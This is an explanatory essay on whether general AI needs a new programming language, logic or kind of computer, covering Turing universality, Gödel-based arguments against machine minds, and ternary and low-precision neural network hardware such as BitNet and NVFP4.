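# Does general AI need a new programming language, logic or kind of computer?

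## What does it mean to say that AI needs a new language or logic?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Nearly all AI today runs on ordinary digital computers, and engineers write most of its software in the programming language Python. Some researchers argue that this is the wrong starting point, and that general intelligence will come far too slowly, or not at all, from machines that work in zeros and ones, from a programming language that wasn't designed for AI, or from a logic in which every statement is either true or false. Others accept today's computers but see the design of present AI systems as the problem. Still others think that nothing fundamental is missing and that larger versions of present systems will achieve general intelligence.

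Much of the confusion comes from the words "language" and "binary". "Language" can mean the code that engineers write, the numbers inside a trained system, or the sentences the system produces. "Binary" describes some parts of a computer exactly but barely applies to others.

### What would count as AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "a well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, divide them into ten abilities worth 10% each, and count a score of 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, though GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. These scores do not cover the stronger models released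 since.

That definition deliberately leaves out physical skill and specialised economic know-how. The Charter of OpenAI, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet the Charter's definition and still fail a psychologist's memory test. A machine that depends on a person's prompts might meet the psychological definition but not the Charter's, since *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological definition leaves open whether such dependence is allowed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.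 Whether AGI needs a new language, logic or kind of computer can therefore depend on the definition of AGI.

### How today's systems work

The argument centres on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. For each piece of text, a transformer calculates how relevant the other available pieces are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance.

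This arithmetic depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that training sets. In *Tensor Logic*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2025) uses an example with four weights, 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3, and four inputs, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives an output of 1.2. Suppose the right answer was 2. The squared error, or loss, is then 0.8² = 0.64. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight as −2(t − y) times the weight's input, where t is the target and y is the output. The rate is −1.6 for the two weights whose input was 1, and 0 for the others. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small fraction of this rate. With a fraction of one tenth, 1.9 becomes 2.06 and −0.7 becomes −0.54. The output rises to 1.52 and the loss falls to about 0.23. Training an LLM repeats this kind of correction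 over enormous amounts of text, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Scaling means improving such a system by adding computing power, data, weights (also called parameters) or thinking time while keeping its basic design.

### Where the zeros and ones are

The lowest layer of a running LLM consists of physical states. The voltage in a chip's circuits varies continuously, and designers treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Physics World simplifies this by describing the transistors as tiny switches that represent 0 or 1. The next layer up consists of bits, which are exactly binary because each has only two possible values.

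Number formats come next, and this is where intuitions about binary machines tend to go wrong. Suppose a system has to store a degree of belief, say that rain tomorrow is 70% likely. A 16-bit format that is common in neural networks stores 0.7 like this:

0 01111110 0110011

The first bit gives the sign, here plus. The next eight encode 126, from which the format subtracts 127 to get the exponent, so the multiplier is 2⁻¹, or one half. The last seven encode 51, which stands for 51/128. The stored value is (1 + 51/128) × ½ = 0.69921875, which misses 0.7 by less than a thousandth. A 32-bit format of the same type misses it by roughly a hundred-millionth. Sixteen yes-or-no bits can therefore encode a belief that lies between yes and no, and more bits will bring it as close to 0.7 as needed. In practice, engineers often want fewer bits. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists lower-precision arithmetic,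 where exactness is unnecessary, among the ways to make AI hardware more efficient.

Machine instructions have the chip perform simple steps, such as fetching two of these numbers, multiplying them, and adding the result to a third. Engineers seldom write such instructions by hand. They write Python, and software libraries such as PyTorch turn a line that multiplies two tables of numbers into the instructions that carry it out. The choice of programming language matters a great deal to the people who write the code, but the chip receives the same kind of instructions whichever language they choose.

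That Python code doesn't contain the fact that Paris is in France. An LLM stores what it has learned about Paris in its weights and in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, objects or relations inside the network. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The top level is text. The network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. The output is discrete again, but the software chooses among tens of thousands of pieces rather than between two options, and the resulting sentence can still contain the word "probably".

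A neural network on a binary chip is not a set of yes-or-no rules, because its output can change by degrees as the evidence gets stronger or weaker. Datalog does use yes-or-no rules. It is a simple language for logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer derives answers from them. For example, a rule can say that x is an ancestor of z if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z. Given that Alice is an ancestor of Bob and Bob is a parent of Charlie, the computer derives that Alice is an ancestor of Charlie. If either fact is missing, it derives nothing. In the toy network, the original output was 1.2. Many networks use an S-shaped curve to squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1, and this curve turns 1.2 into 0.77. Halving the input on the weight of 1.9 weakens the evidence and lowers the result to 0.56.

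The chip does its multiplication with "and", "or" and "not", so one could in principle write out the whole network as a single formula of two-valued logic. But the variables in that formula would stand for things like "the ninth bit of this weight is 1", not "Socrates is mortal". The chip's use of two-valued logic therefore does not settle how the network represents Socrates.

### How Boole's logic got into the circuits

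The suspicion that computers impose a narrow theory of thought on AI has a credible historical basis. In 1854 the English mathematician George Boole presented his two-valued algebra as a serious investigation of "the laws of thought". The standard example, in a history of computing published by the investment firm a16z, is "all men are mortal". Boole's method turns this into x = x · y, where x is the set of men and y is the set of mortals, which means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

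Eight decades later, Claude Shannon, an engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found another use for Boole's algebra. In his master's thesis, *Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon 1940), which he signed in August 1937, he studied the networks of switches in telephone exchanges and industrial controls. He wrote 1 for an open (broken) path through a network and 0 for a closed one, the reverse of the modern convention. Two switches in series then behave like "or", since the path is open if either switch is open, and two in parallel behave like "and". An engineer could write a circuit as an equation, simplify it by Boole's rules, and read off a circuit that did the same job with fewer parts.

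One of Shannon's examples was a circuit that adds two binary numbers. In each column it combines three digits, one from each number and one carried over. The sum digit is 1 if one or three of them are 1, and the carry is 1 if two or three of them are. Shannon said that any number base would work, but that base two made the circuit much simpler. He also mentioned in a footnote that logicians had begun to study systems with more than two truth values. He chose two values because they suited switches and reduced the number of parts. Boole's theory of the mind played no role in the argument, and the use of his algebra in adders is poor evidence that programs running on them must reason as Boole thought people do.

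### Four claims that people run together

The hardware claim holds that AI needs a different physical computer. Kirkpatrick (2025) states it in the subtitle of *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*: "new computing paradigms would be needed for ...". One argument for this is that neurons do more complicated things than transistors, and another is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. The second argument concerns logic, so a new material would help only if the new device could compute something that no present computer can. Brains and digital machines have not always seemed so different. John von Neumann, whose 1945 report laid out the modern computer, considered the nervous system "prima facie digital", according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

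The language claim is that the people who build AI need a better programming language. Domingos writes that progress is "hindered by the lack of a programming language with all the requisite features", and compares the situation to physics before calculus. He says Python was never meant for AI, and that its libraries support learning well but not automated reasoning at all. He adds that the older AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were poorly suited to large problems and to learning. His candidate, tensor logic, expresses neural networks and logical rules in a single kind of equation, so it is also partly a proposal about what goes on inside the system.

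The claim about logic is that the system needs a different logic or way of representing things internally. According to an article in The Conversation, binary logic "often falls short of describing how living things or human intelligence work". The article suggests replacing the two values true and false with a mathematics of symmetries, such as the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron looking unchanged. This objection only partly applies to present AI, because embeddings are not two-valued. It would apply better to systems of explicit rules.

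The architecture claim is that AI needs a different design or way of learning, whatever the chip and programming language. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, holds that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. The zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded for long-term memory fit this view, since an ordinary LLM's weights stay fixed once training ends. But they don't establish it, because the remedy could be a new architecture, an external memory or further training.

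A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other three. For example, a radically new architecture could be written in Python and run on today's chips, and a company could build a brain-inspired chip and run an ordinary transformer on it.

### Possible, affordable, learnable

Each claim can also be made at three strengths, and the evidence that supports one strength often does nothing for another.

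The strongest claim is that existing languages, logics and computers cannot produce general intelligence with any amount of time and memory. Kirkpatrick's point about theorems, if it works, is a claim of this kind. One difficulty for it is the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate whatever any step-by-step method can. *The modern phlogiston*, in The Conversation, argues more bluntly that a computed model of flight does not fly. This is obviously true of flight, but the argument is weaker when the product is itself information. A computer that works out a correct proof has produced a proof, and both definitions of AGI given above are based on what a system can do.

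A weaker claim is that general AI is possible with existing tools but would involve too much overhead, the extra time or memory that one kind of machine needs to imitate another. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that ordinary chips are badly suited to emulating a whole brain, but describes its three barriers as "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs". It adds that its analysis does not cover other routes to AGI, such as scaling transformers. The article on symmetries makes a similar concession when it calls its alternative "just as powerful" as binary logic and says that the two differ in which computations they make easy.

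Learnability is a separate question, because a network may be able to represent a procedure and run it efficiently while training never finds the weights that produce it. The ancestor rules are a useful test. A programmer can write them in two lines, and they hold for family trees of any depth. Domingos notes that some programs can work out such rules from a small database of parents and ancestors. We can't tell from the number of values in a bit or the price of a chip whether a neural network can do the same from examples and still answer correctly for longer chains of generations than any in its training data.

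## Can a binary computer do everything a general intelligence would have to do?

The strongest claim against today's computers is that no amount of time or memory would let them match a human mind. Testing this claim requires an exact account of what a computer can do with unlimited time and memory. The English mathematician Alan Turing gave one in 1936, before electronic computers existed.

### A machine that can imitate any other

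Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a person doing calculations on squared paper. His model replaces the paper with a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which correspond to the person's states of mind. The current state and symbol determine the next step: the machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving every second square free for rough work:

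| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

Turing then turned such tables into strings of letters. The first line becomes DADDCRDAA, which means that in state 1 (DA), on a blank square (D), the machine prints 0 (DC), moves right (R) and goes into state 2 (DAA). Replacing each letter, and the semicolon that ends each line, with a digit turns the whole table into the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. One machine's description can therefore be written on another machine's tape. Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description and prints whatever the described machine would have printed. It finds the line that matches the current state and symbol, carries it out, and repeats.

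Ordinary digital computers are universal in this sense, except for their limited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that a universal machine has unlimited memory, while engineers can extend a real computer's memory only so far.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets four conditions for a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and it demands no insight or ingenuity. The thesis has no generally accepted proof, partly because "method" is an informal notion, and Turing thought that all arguments for it were in the end appeals to intuition. But good evidence supports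 it. The American logician Alonzo Church independently defined calculation as repeated substitution in formulas, other logicians defined it through recursive functions, and their definitions cover exactly the same functions as Turing's.

Python, LISP and Prolog can each simulate any Turing machine, and a Turing machine can run programs written in any of them, so all three can compute the same things. A new language may make AI much easier to write, but it can't make anything computable that wasn't before.

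There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. Suppose that a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described. Turing proved a close relative of this result in 1936, and Martin Davis formulated the halting problem itself in the 1950s.

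Being unable to solve the halting problem doesn't obviously separate computers from people. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards, and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes, will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A general method for the halting problem would therefore settle that conjecture and many others mechanically, whereas mathematicians have to work on them one by one. A computer could fail to solve the halting problem and still match people, unless human minds can do something that no Turing machine can.

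### Why more symbols add no power

Turing's definition doesn't restrict the machine to two symbols, but a short proof shows that a machine with three symbols, or a thousand, can compute no more than a machine with two.

Take any machine whose tape uses k different symbols, counting the blank as one. A row of b bits has 2ᵇ patterns, so every symbol can have its own pattern as long as 2ᵇ is at least k. The smallest suitable b is the next whole number at or above log₂ k. For three symbols, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so b is 2. For a thousand symbols, b is 10. Now replace each square of the old tape with a block of b squares that hold only 0s and 1s, using all 0s for the blank. The binary machine imitates one step of the old machine like this:

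1. It reads the b bits from left to right and records them by changing its own state. This takes a finite number of extra states, because there are only 2ᵇ patterns.
2. At the last bit, its state identifies the old symbol, and therefore the rule that the old machine would have followed.
3. It goes back over the block from right to left and writes the code of the new symbol.
4. It moves to the block on the left or right, as the rule requires, and enters the state that corresponds to the old machine's next state.

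This takes at most 3b − 2 binary steps, which is 4 for three symbols and 28 for a thousand. The number stays the same however long the calculation runs. Turing had already observed that a sequence of symbols can always replace a single one, as when people write seventeen as 17.

The same coding works for logic. Consider a logic with three values: false, unknown and true. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. Let 00 stand for false, 01 for unknown and 11 for true, and leave the pattern 10 unused. The truth table for "and" is then:

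| and | false (00) | unknown (01) | true (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **false (00)** | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| **unknown (01)** | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| **true (11)** | 00 | 01 | 11 |

With this code, a chip can work out the answer without looking anything up, by applying ordinary two-valued "and" to the two left-hand bits and then to the two right-hand bits. For unknown and true, the left-hand bits are 0 and 1, which give 0, and the right-hand bits are 1 and 1, which give 1. The result is 01, or unknown. A standard 64-bit processor can do this for 32 pairs of three-valued statements with a single instruction. Programmers may still have good reasons to prefer a three-valued logic, for example when a database has gaps, but a binary computer can run it.

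### Brains and continuous quantities

The proof doesn't cover a logic with infinitely many truth values, or a brain whose voltages vary continuously, because a fixed number of bits can't label every point of a continuum. The physicist David Deutsch similarly argued in 1985 that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a classical physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore states the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis more cautiously, as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

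How much accuracy a simulated brain would need depends on how much its signals can convey. Claude Shannon, who had brought Boole's algebra to switching circuits, worked out a limit for communication channels in the late 1940s. The capacity of a channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of its frequency range in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. For a signal with a range of 1,000 Hz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, this gives 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 10,000 bits a second. One can think of such a signal as taking 2,000 independent values a second, with enough noise to leave about 32 distinguishable levels for each value, worth about 5 bits. If there were no noise at all, the capacity would be infinite. Signals in the brain are noisy, so a continuous voltage there carries a finite amount of usable information.

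Shannon's formula is about communication and doesn't prove that a computer can simulate a brain. In a chaotic system, a difference far smaller than the noise can grow until it changes the outcome, so a digital copy of someone's brain would probably soon drift away from the original. But the original would also have taken a different course if its noise had been slightly different, and general intelligence doesn't require predicting one particular brain. Turing made this reply in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), using the example of an analogue machine that calculates π. The machine might give slightly different values on different occasions, and a digital computer couldn't predict which, but the computer could still give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities.

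### Infinite precision and infinite speed

Without noise, continuous machines can be much more powerful in theory. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple artificial neurons that feed their outputs back in as inputs. If the weights are fractions such as 3/7, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat, then for every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, some network can answer it, though it may take exponential time.

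The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. If all programs are numbered, and the nth binary digit of a weight is 1 when the nth program stops and 0 when it doesn't, a network that reads the digits one by one will solve the halting problem. But no step-by-step method could have produced that weight, so the network only retrieves answers that were in it from the start. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a run of T steps depends only on a number of digits proportional to T, so an ordinary computer with the right finite string of digits could reproduce any run.

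Noise removes the advantage of infinite precision. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998) that, under broad conditions, even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces analogue machines to the power of finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length. Noise of one part in a thousand hides everything after about the tenth binary digit of a weight. Anyone who proposes that brains get their abilities from infinitely precise quantities would have to explain how that precision survives the noise in warm, wet tissue.

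Other designs for hypercomputers, machines that would compute what no Turing machine can, rely on infinitely many steps. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, it finishes infinitely many steps in two moments. To determine whether a program stops, it writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two moments, the square holds the correct answer.

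No known physical mechanism can keep doubling its speed like this. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed using the effect of gravity on time instead, and describe their design as "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles". In more ordinary physics, Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate, although it is unclear whether those starting conditions are physically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the physical version of the thesis as an open question. But the possibility that a hypercomputer exists somewhere in the universe is very weak evidence that the human brain is one.

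### Quantum machines

Deutsch's own answer to the problem of continuity was to propose a different machine, a universal quantum computer. His 1985 principle holds that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He didn't prove that the quantum computer could do this. Standard quantum computers can't compute anything that binary computers can't, although his proposal can seem to imply otherwise.

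A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It has two amplitudes, numbers whose squared sizes give the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Every operation in a quantum computer multiplies and adds amplitudes according to a known rule. A classical computer can do the same arithmetic to as many digits as the problem requires, calculate the final probabilities, and use a source of random numbers to choose an outcome with those probabilities.

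A binary computer can need impractical amounts of memory and time to simulate a quantum computer. Fifty qubits have about 1.1 quadrillion amplitudes, which would fill 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods save memory by recalculating amplitudes instead of storing them, but the running time of every known general method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible. If it is, quantum computers refute the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can imitate any computing device with no more than a polynomial slowdown. The original thesis, which is not about speed, would be unaffected. None of this settles whether quantum chips would be useful for AI in practice.

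Some questions in quantum physics are uncomputable. The physicist Toby Cubitt and his colleagues studied whether certain model materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next, and proved that deciding this in general is at least as hard as the halting problem. A computer might still be able to simulate such a material step by step, just as it can run a program without being able to tell whether it will ever stop. Cubitt also concedes that the models are somewhat artificial.

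### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain must depend on physics that goes beyond present quantum mechanics and that no computer can simulate. He bases this argument on a theorem of logic, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas did in an earlier version. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes Penrose's argument among those that deny a computer could match a human's inputs and outputs. If the argument is correct, a computer couldn't behave like a human mathematician, whether or not the computer was conscious. Kirkpatrick's remark about theorems outside the logic of computers is similar.

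In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any formal system S (a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof) with enough arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, that proof could be checked within S, so S would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite. So if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true because this is what it states.

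Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some system S.
2. If S is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. Therefore a human being can do something that the machine can't, and the human mind isn't that machine.

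Lucas offers this as a method to use against any machine proposed as a model of the mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms only produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

The third step is the weakest. Gödel showed that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent, where S is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper was published. Gödel's second theorem strengthens the objection, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either.

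Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice a contradiction in their beliefs try to get rid of it, whereas in classical logic an inconsistent system proves every statement. This describes people fairly, but it could also describe a program that makes mistakes and corrects them. The hardware can follow its rules perfectly while the program's answers are only good guesses, as an LLM's often are. The first step fails for such a program, since its answers aren't the theorems of a consistent system. Turing made this point in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent.

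Paul Benacerraf objected that people might be machines too complicated to understand themselves. We would then have a Gödel sentence, but nobody could write it down, let alone see that it was true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, while Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but nobody would conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

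Penrose developed a new version in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separated it from the more familiar argument in the same book and found it much more interesting. In Penrose's (1996) restatement, a mathematician supposes, without needing to know, that a formal system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is then sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it. But she reached that sentence using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F, all of which F′ contains, so F′ should be able to prove it. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that she isn't F, whichever system F may be.

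Chalmers blames the contradiction on a different assumption, that the mathematician can know her own methods are sound. Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, supports this by arguing that the same contradiction would arise even if F weren't computational, so computation isn't its source. Penrose accepts that unrestricted belief in one's own soundness leads to paradox, but says his argument needs only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a system that judges all such statements correctly, which no computer could do, and points out that this system can believe in its own soundness without contradiction.

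That answer shows that a mind with superhuman powers could consistently trust itself, but not that human mathematicians have those powers or that their confidence in their methods amounts to knowledge. Penrose says that his argument concerns an idealised mathematician, but AGI has to match real ones, who sometimes publish mistaken proofs. He accepted several technical corrections from the logician Solomon Feferman but maintained that they didn't undermine his main argument.

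Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, reviews the history and concludes that the theorems alone don't imply that the mind is more than a machine. He says Gödel reached the same conclusion. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim, that a formal system can verify its own consistency in a weaker sense that covers its actual derivations. The standard replies to Lucas and Penrose don't depend on this claim. Gödel's theorem is compatible with a mind that isn't a machine, with a machine that sometimes contradicts itself, and with a consistent machine that can't establish its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose need a further argument to rule out the last two.

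### From "computable" to "intelligent"

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, so it doesn't guarantee that a computer can simulate the brain, although philosophers have sometimes claimed that it does. Getting from computability to intelligence requires a further assumption about physics and biology, that whatever the brain does to produce intelligent behaviour is itself computable, at least closely enough. The logician Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic mechanism whose parts have a minimum size and whose signals have a maximum speed. But he excluded continuous systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discrete machines that don't meet his conditions either. The assumption about the brain is plausible, since nobody has observed an uncomputable process in one,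 but nobody has proved it. It may also be stronger than AGI requires, since a machine could match people at most intellectual tasks by different means.

Even if the assumption is true, the computation could need too much memory or time to be practical. For example, a table with a suitable reply to every possible message of 1,000 characters would be computable in Turing's sense, because it is finite. But with 26 letters and a space, it would have about 10¹⁴³¹ entries, too many to ever store. A program that worked out the replies could be vastly smaller, but we can't estimate from universality how large it would be or how fast it would run.

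Universality also doesn't provide a way to find the program. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of 1,000 bits, and a universal computer can run wrong programs as well as the right one. Training a neural network is one way to search for the right program, but Turing's proof doesn't show whether that search will succeed.

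## Would ternary, analogue, quantum or brain-like hardware make the difference?

A binary machine can simulate one that uses any finite number of symbols, so the realistic case for other hardware is that it would run or train AI with less energy, time or chip area. Any claimed saving depends heavily on the baseline, and the usual one, an ordinary 16-bit neural network on a graphics processing unit (GPU), is getting out of date.

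### Why base three looks better on paper

Writing a number in a larger base takes fewer digits, but each digit has to distinguish more values. Representing N different values in base b takes log_b N digits. If the cost of a digit is proportional to b, the total cost is

b × log_b N = (b / ln b) × ln N

One measure of the hardware a base needs is the base multiplied by the number of digits. For a million values, this is 2 × 19.93, or about 39.9, in base 2 and 3 × 12.58, or about 37.7, in base 3, which is about 5 per cent less. Base 4 gives the same result as base 2, and base 10 gives 60. The measure is proportional to b / ln b, where b is the base. This is smallest when b is e, about 2.718, and 3 is the nearest whole number. Real machines can't use fractions of a digit, so the actual comparison is between 20 binary digits, which give 40, and 13 ternary digits, which give 39.

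Even this small saving depends on a three-valued part needing only one and a half times as much hardware as a two-valued one. That assumption is doubtful because a circuit that must detect a middle voltage tolerates less noise than one that only distinguishes high from low.

Moscow State University completed a ternary computer, the Setun, in 1958 under Sergei Sobolev and Nikolay Brusentsov. Its digits stood for −1, 0 and 1, and a factory in Kazan made fifty machines before production stopped in 1965. The Setun stored each ternary digit in a pair of magnetic cores, which could have held two bits, so its memory lost the theoretical advantage of ternary. Brusentsov had an experimental successor running in 1970, but around that time the Soviet government abandoned original designs and encouraged engineers to copy Western computers, which were binary. In 1973 a group at the State University of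 New York at Buffalo emulated a ternary computer on a binary one and found its speed and price comparable with those of binary machines, which left little reason to build ternary hardware.

### Ternary weights on binary chips

Ternary numbers have since reappeared in language models. In BitNet b1.58, a transformer from Microsoft Research, nearly every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The 1.58 in its name is about log₂ 3, the number of bits needed to pick one of three equally likely values.

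To round a group of weights, the software divides them by their average size and takes the nearest of the three values. The toy network's weights were 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3, with an average size of 1.45. Dividing by 1.45 gives about 0.14, 1.31, −0.48 and 2.07, which round to 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network stores 1.45 once, as a scale factor for the whole group. Multiplying an input by one of the rounded weights only requires adding, subtracting or skipping it. During training the software also keeps a 16-bit copy of every weight, because a correction of a hundredth would otherwise disappear in the rounding.

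The first paper, *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), reported that a model with 3 billion weights used 3.55 times less memory and ran 2.71 times faster than an ordinary model of the same size. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then described a 2-billion-weight version trained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Its average test score was 54.19, against 55.23 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of the ordinary small models in the comparison. BitNet did slightly better on school mathematics and clearly worse on general knowledge. It used 0.4 GB of memory, excluding embeddings, compared with Qwen's 2.6 GB, and took 29 milliseconds per token on a laptop, compared with Qwen's 65.

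Their energy figure, 0.028 joules against 0.347, is weaker evidence because it is an estimate that counts additions and multiplications but leaves out the energy used to fetch weights from memory. The memory saving is also smaller against a better baseline. When Ma and colleagues compressed Qwen to 4-bit weights, it needed only 0.7 GB, although its average score fell to about three points below BitNet's.

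All of this ran on binary hardware. The GPU version of BitNet packs four ternary weights into each byte and unpacks them just before use. Five would fit, since 3⁵ is 243 and a byte has 256 patterns. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) uses even less space by exploiting how common zeros are. One bit records whether a weight is zero, and only nonzero weights get a second bit, for the sign. If a fraction z of the weights are zero, the average is 2 − z bits per weight. In the model with the most zeros, z was 0.515 and the average was 1.485 bits, less than the 1.58 bits that a ternary digit can carry. The method sped up text generation by up to 18% on ordinary processors and 27% on Intel's GPUs.

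Their survey of 29 ternary models includes one with 8 billion weights trained from scratch, a 20-billion-weight reasoning model, and a 235-billion-weight model converted from an ordinary one. Such conversions reduce accuracy, though less in larger models. In *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model kept an average of 78.5% of its score above chance, and a 4-billion-weight model 69.6%. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) also found smaller models more sensitive, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of text used for the conversion. It is not yet known whether a ternary model trained from scratch can keep up at the size of today's strongest systems.

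### From sixteen bits to four

Mainstream developers have cut precision too, from 16 bits to 8 and now to 4. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so each small block of numbers also has a scale factor. For the toy network a scale of 0.5 works well, and the usual inputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 then give:

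| Format | Weights after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 1.9, −0.7, 3 | 1.2 |
| 4-bit with scale 0.5 | 0.25, 2, −0.75, 3 | 1.25 |
| Ternary with scale 1.45 | 0, 1.45, 0, 1.45 | 1.45 |

A large network can adjust to such errors while it trains. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it trained a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens this way. Switching copies of the half-trained model to 16 bits for a while improved the loss by less than 0.4% on average. This test only approximates a comparison with a full 16-bit run, which would have been very expensive. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) made full comparisons on smaller models in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and ended with losses within about 0.8% and 1.2% of 16-bit training. But they kept the last 15% of each network in 16 bits. When they put every layer of an 8-billion-weight model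 into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

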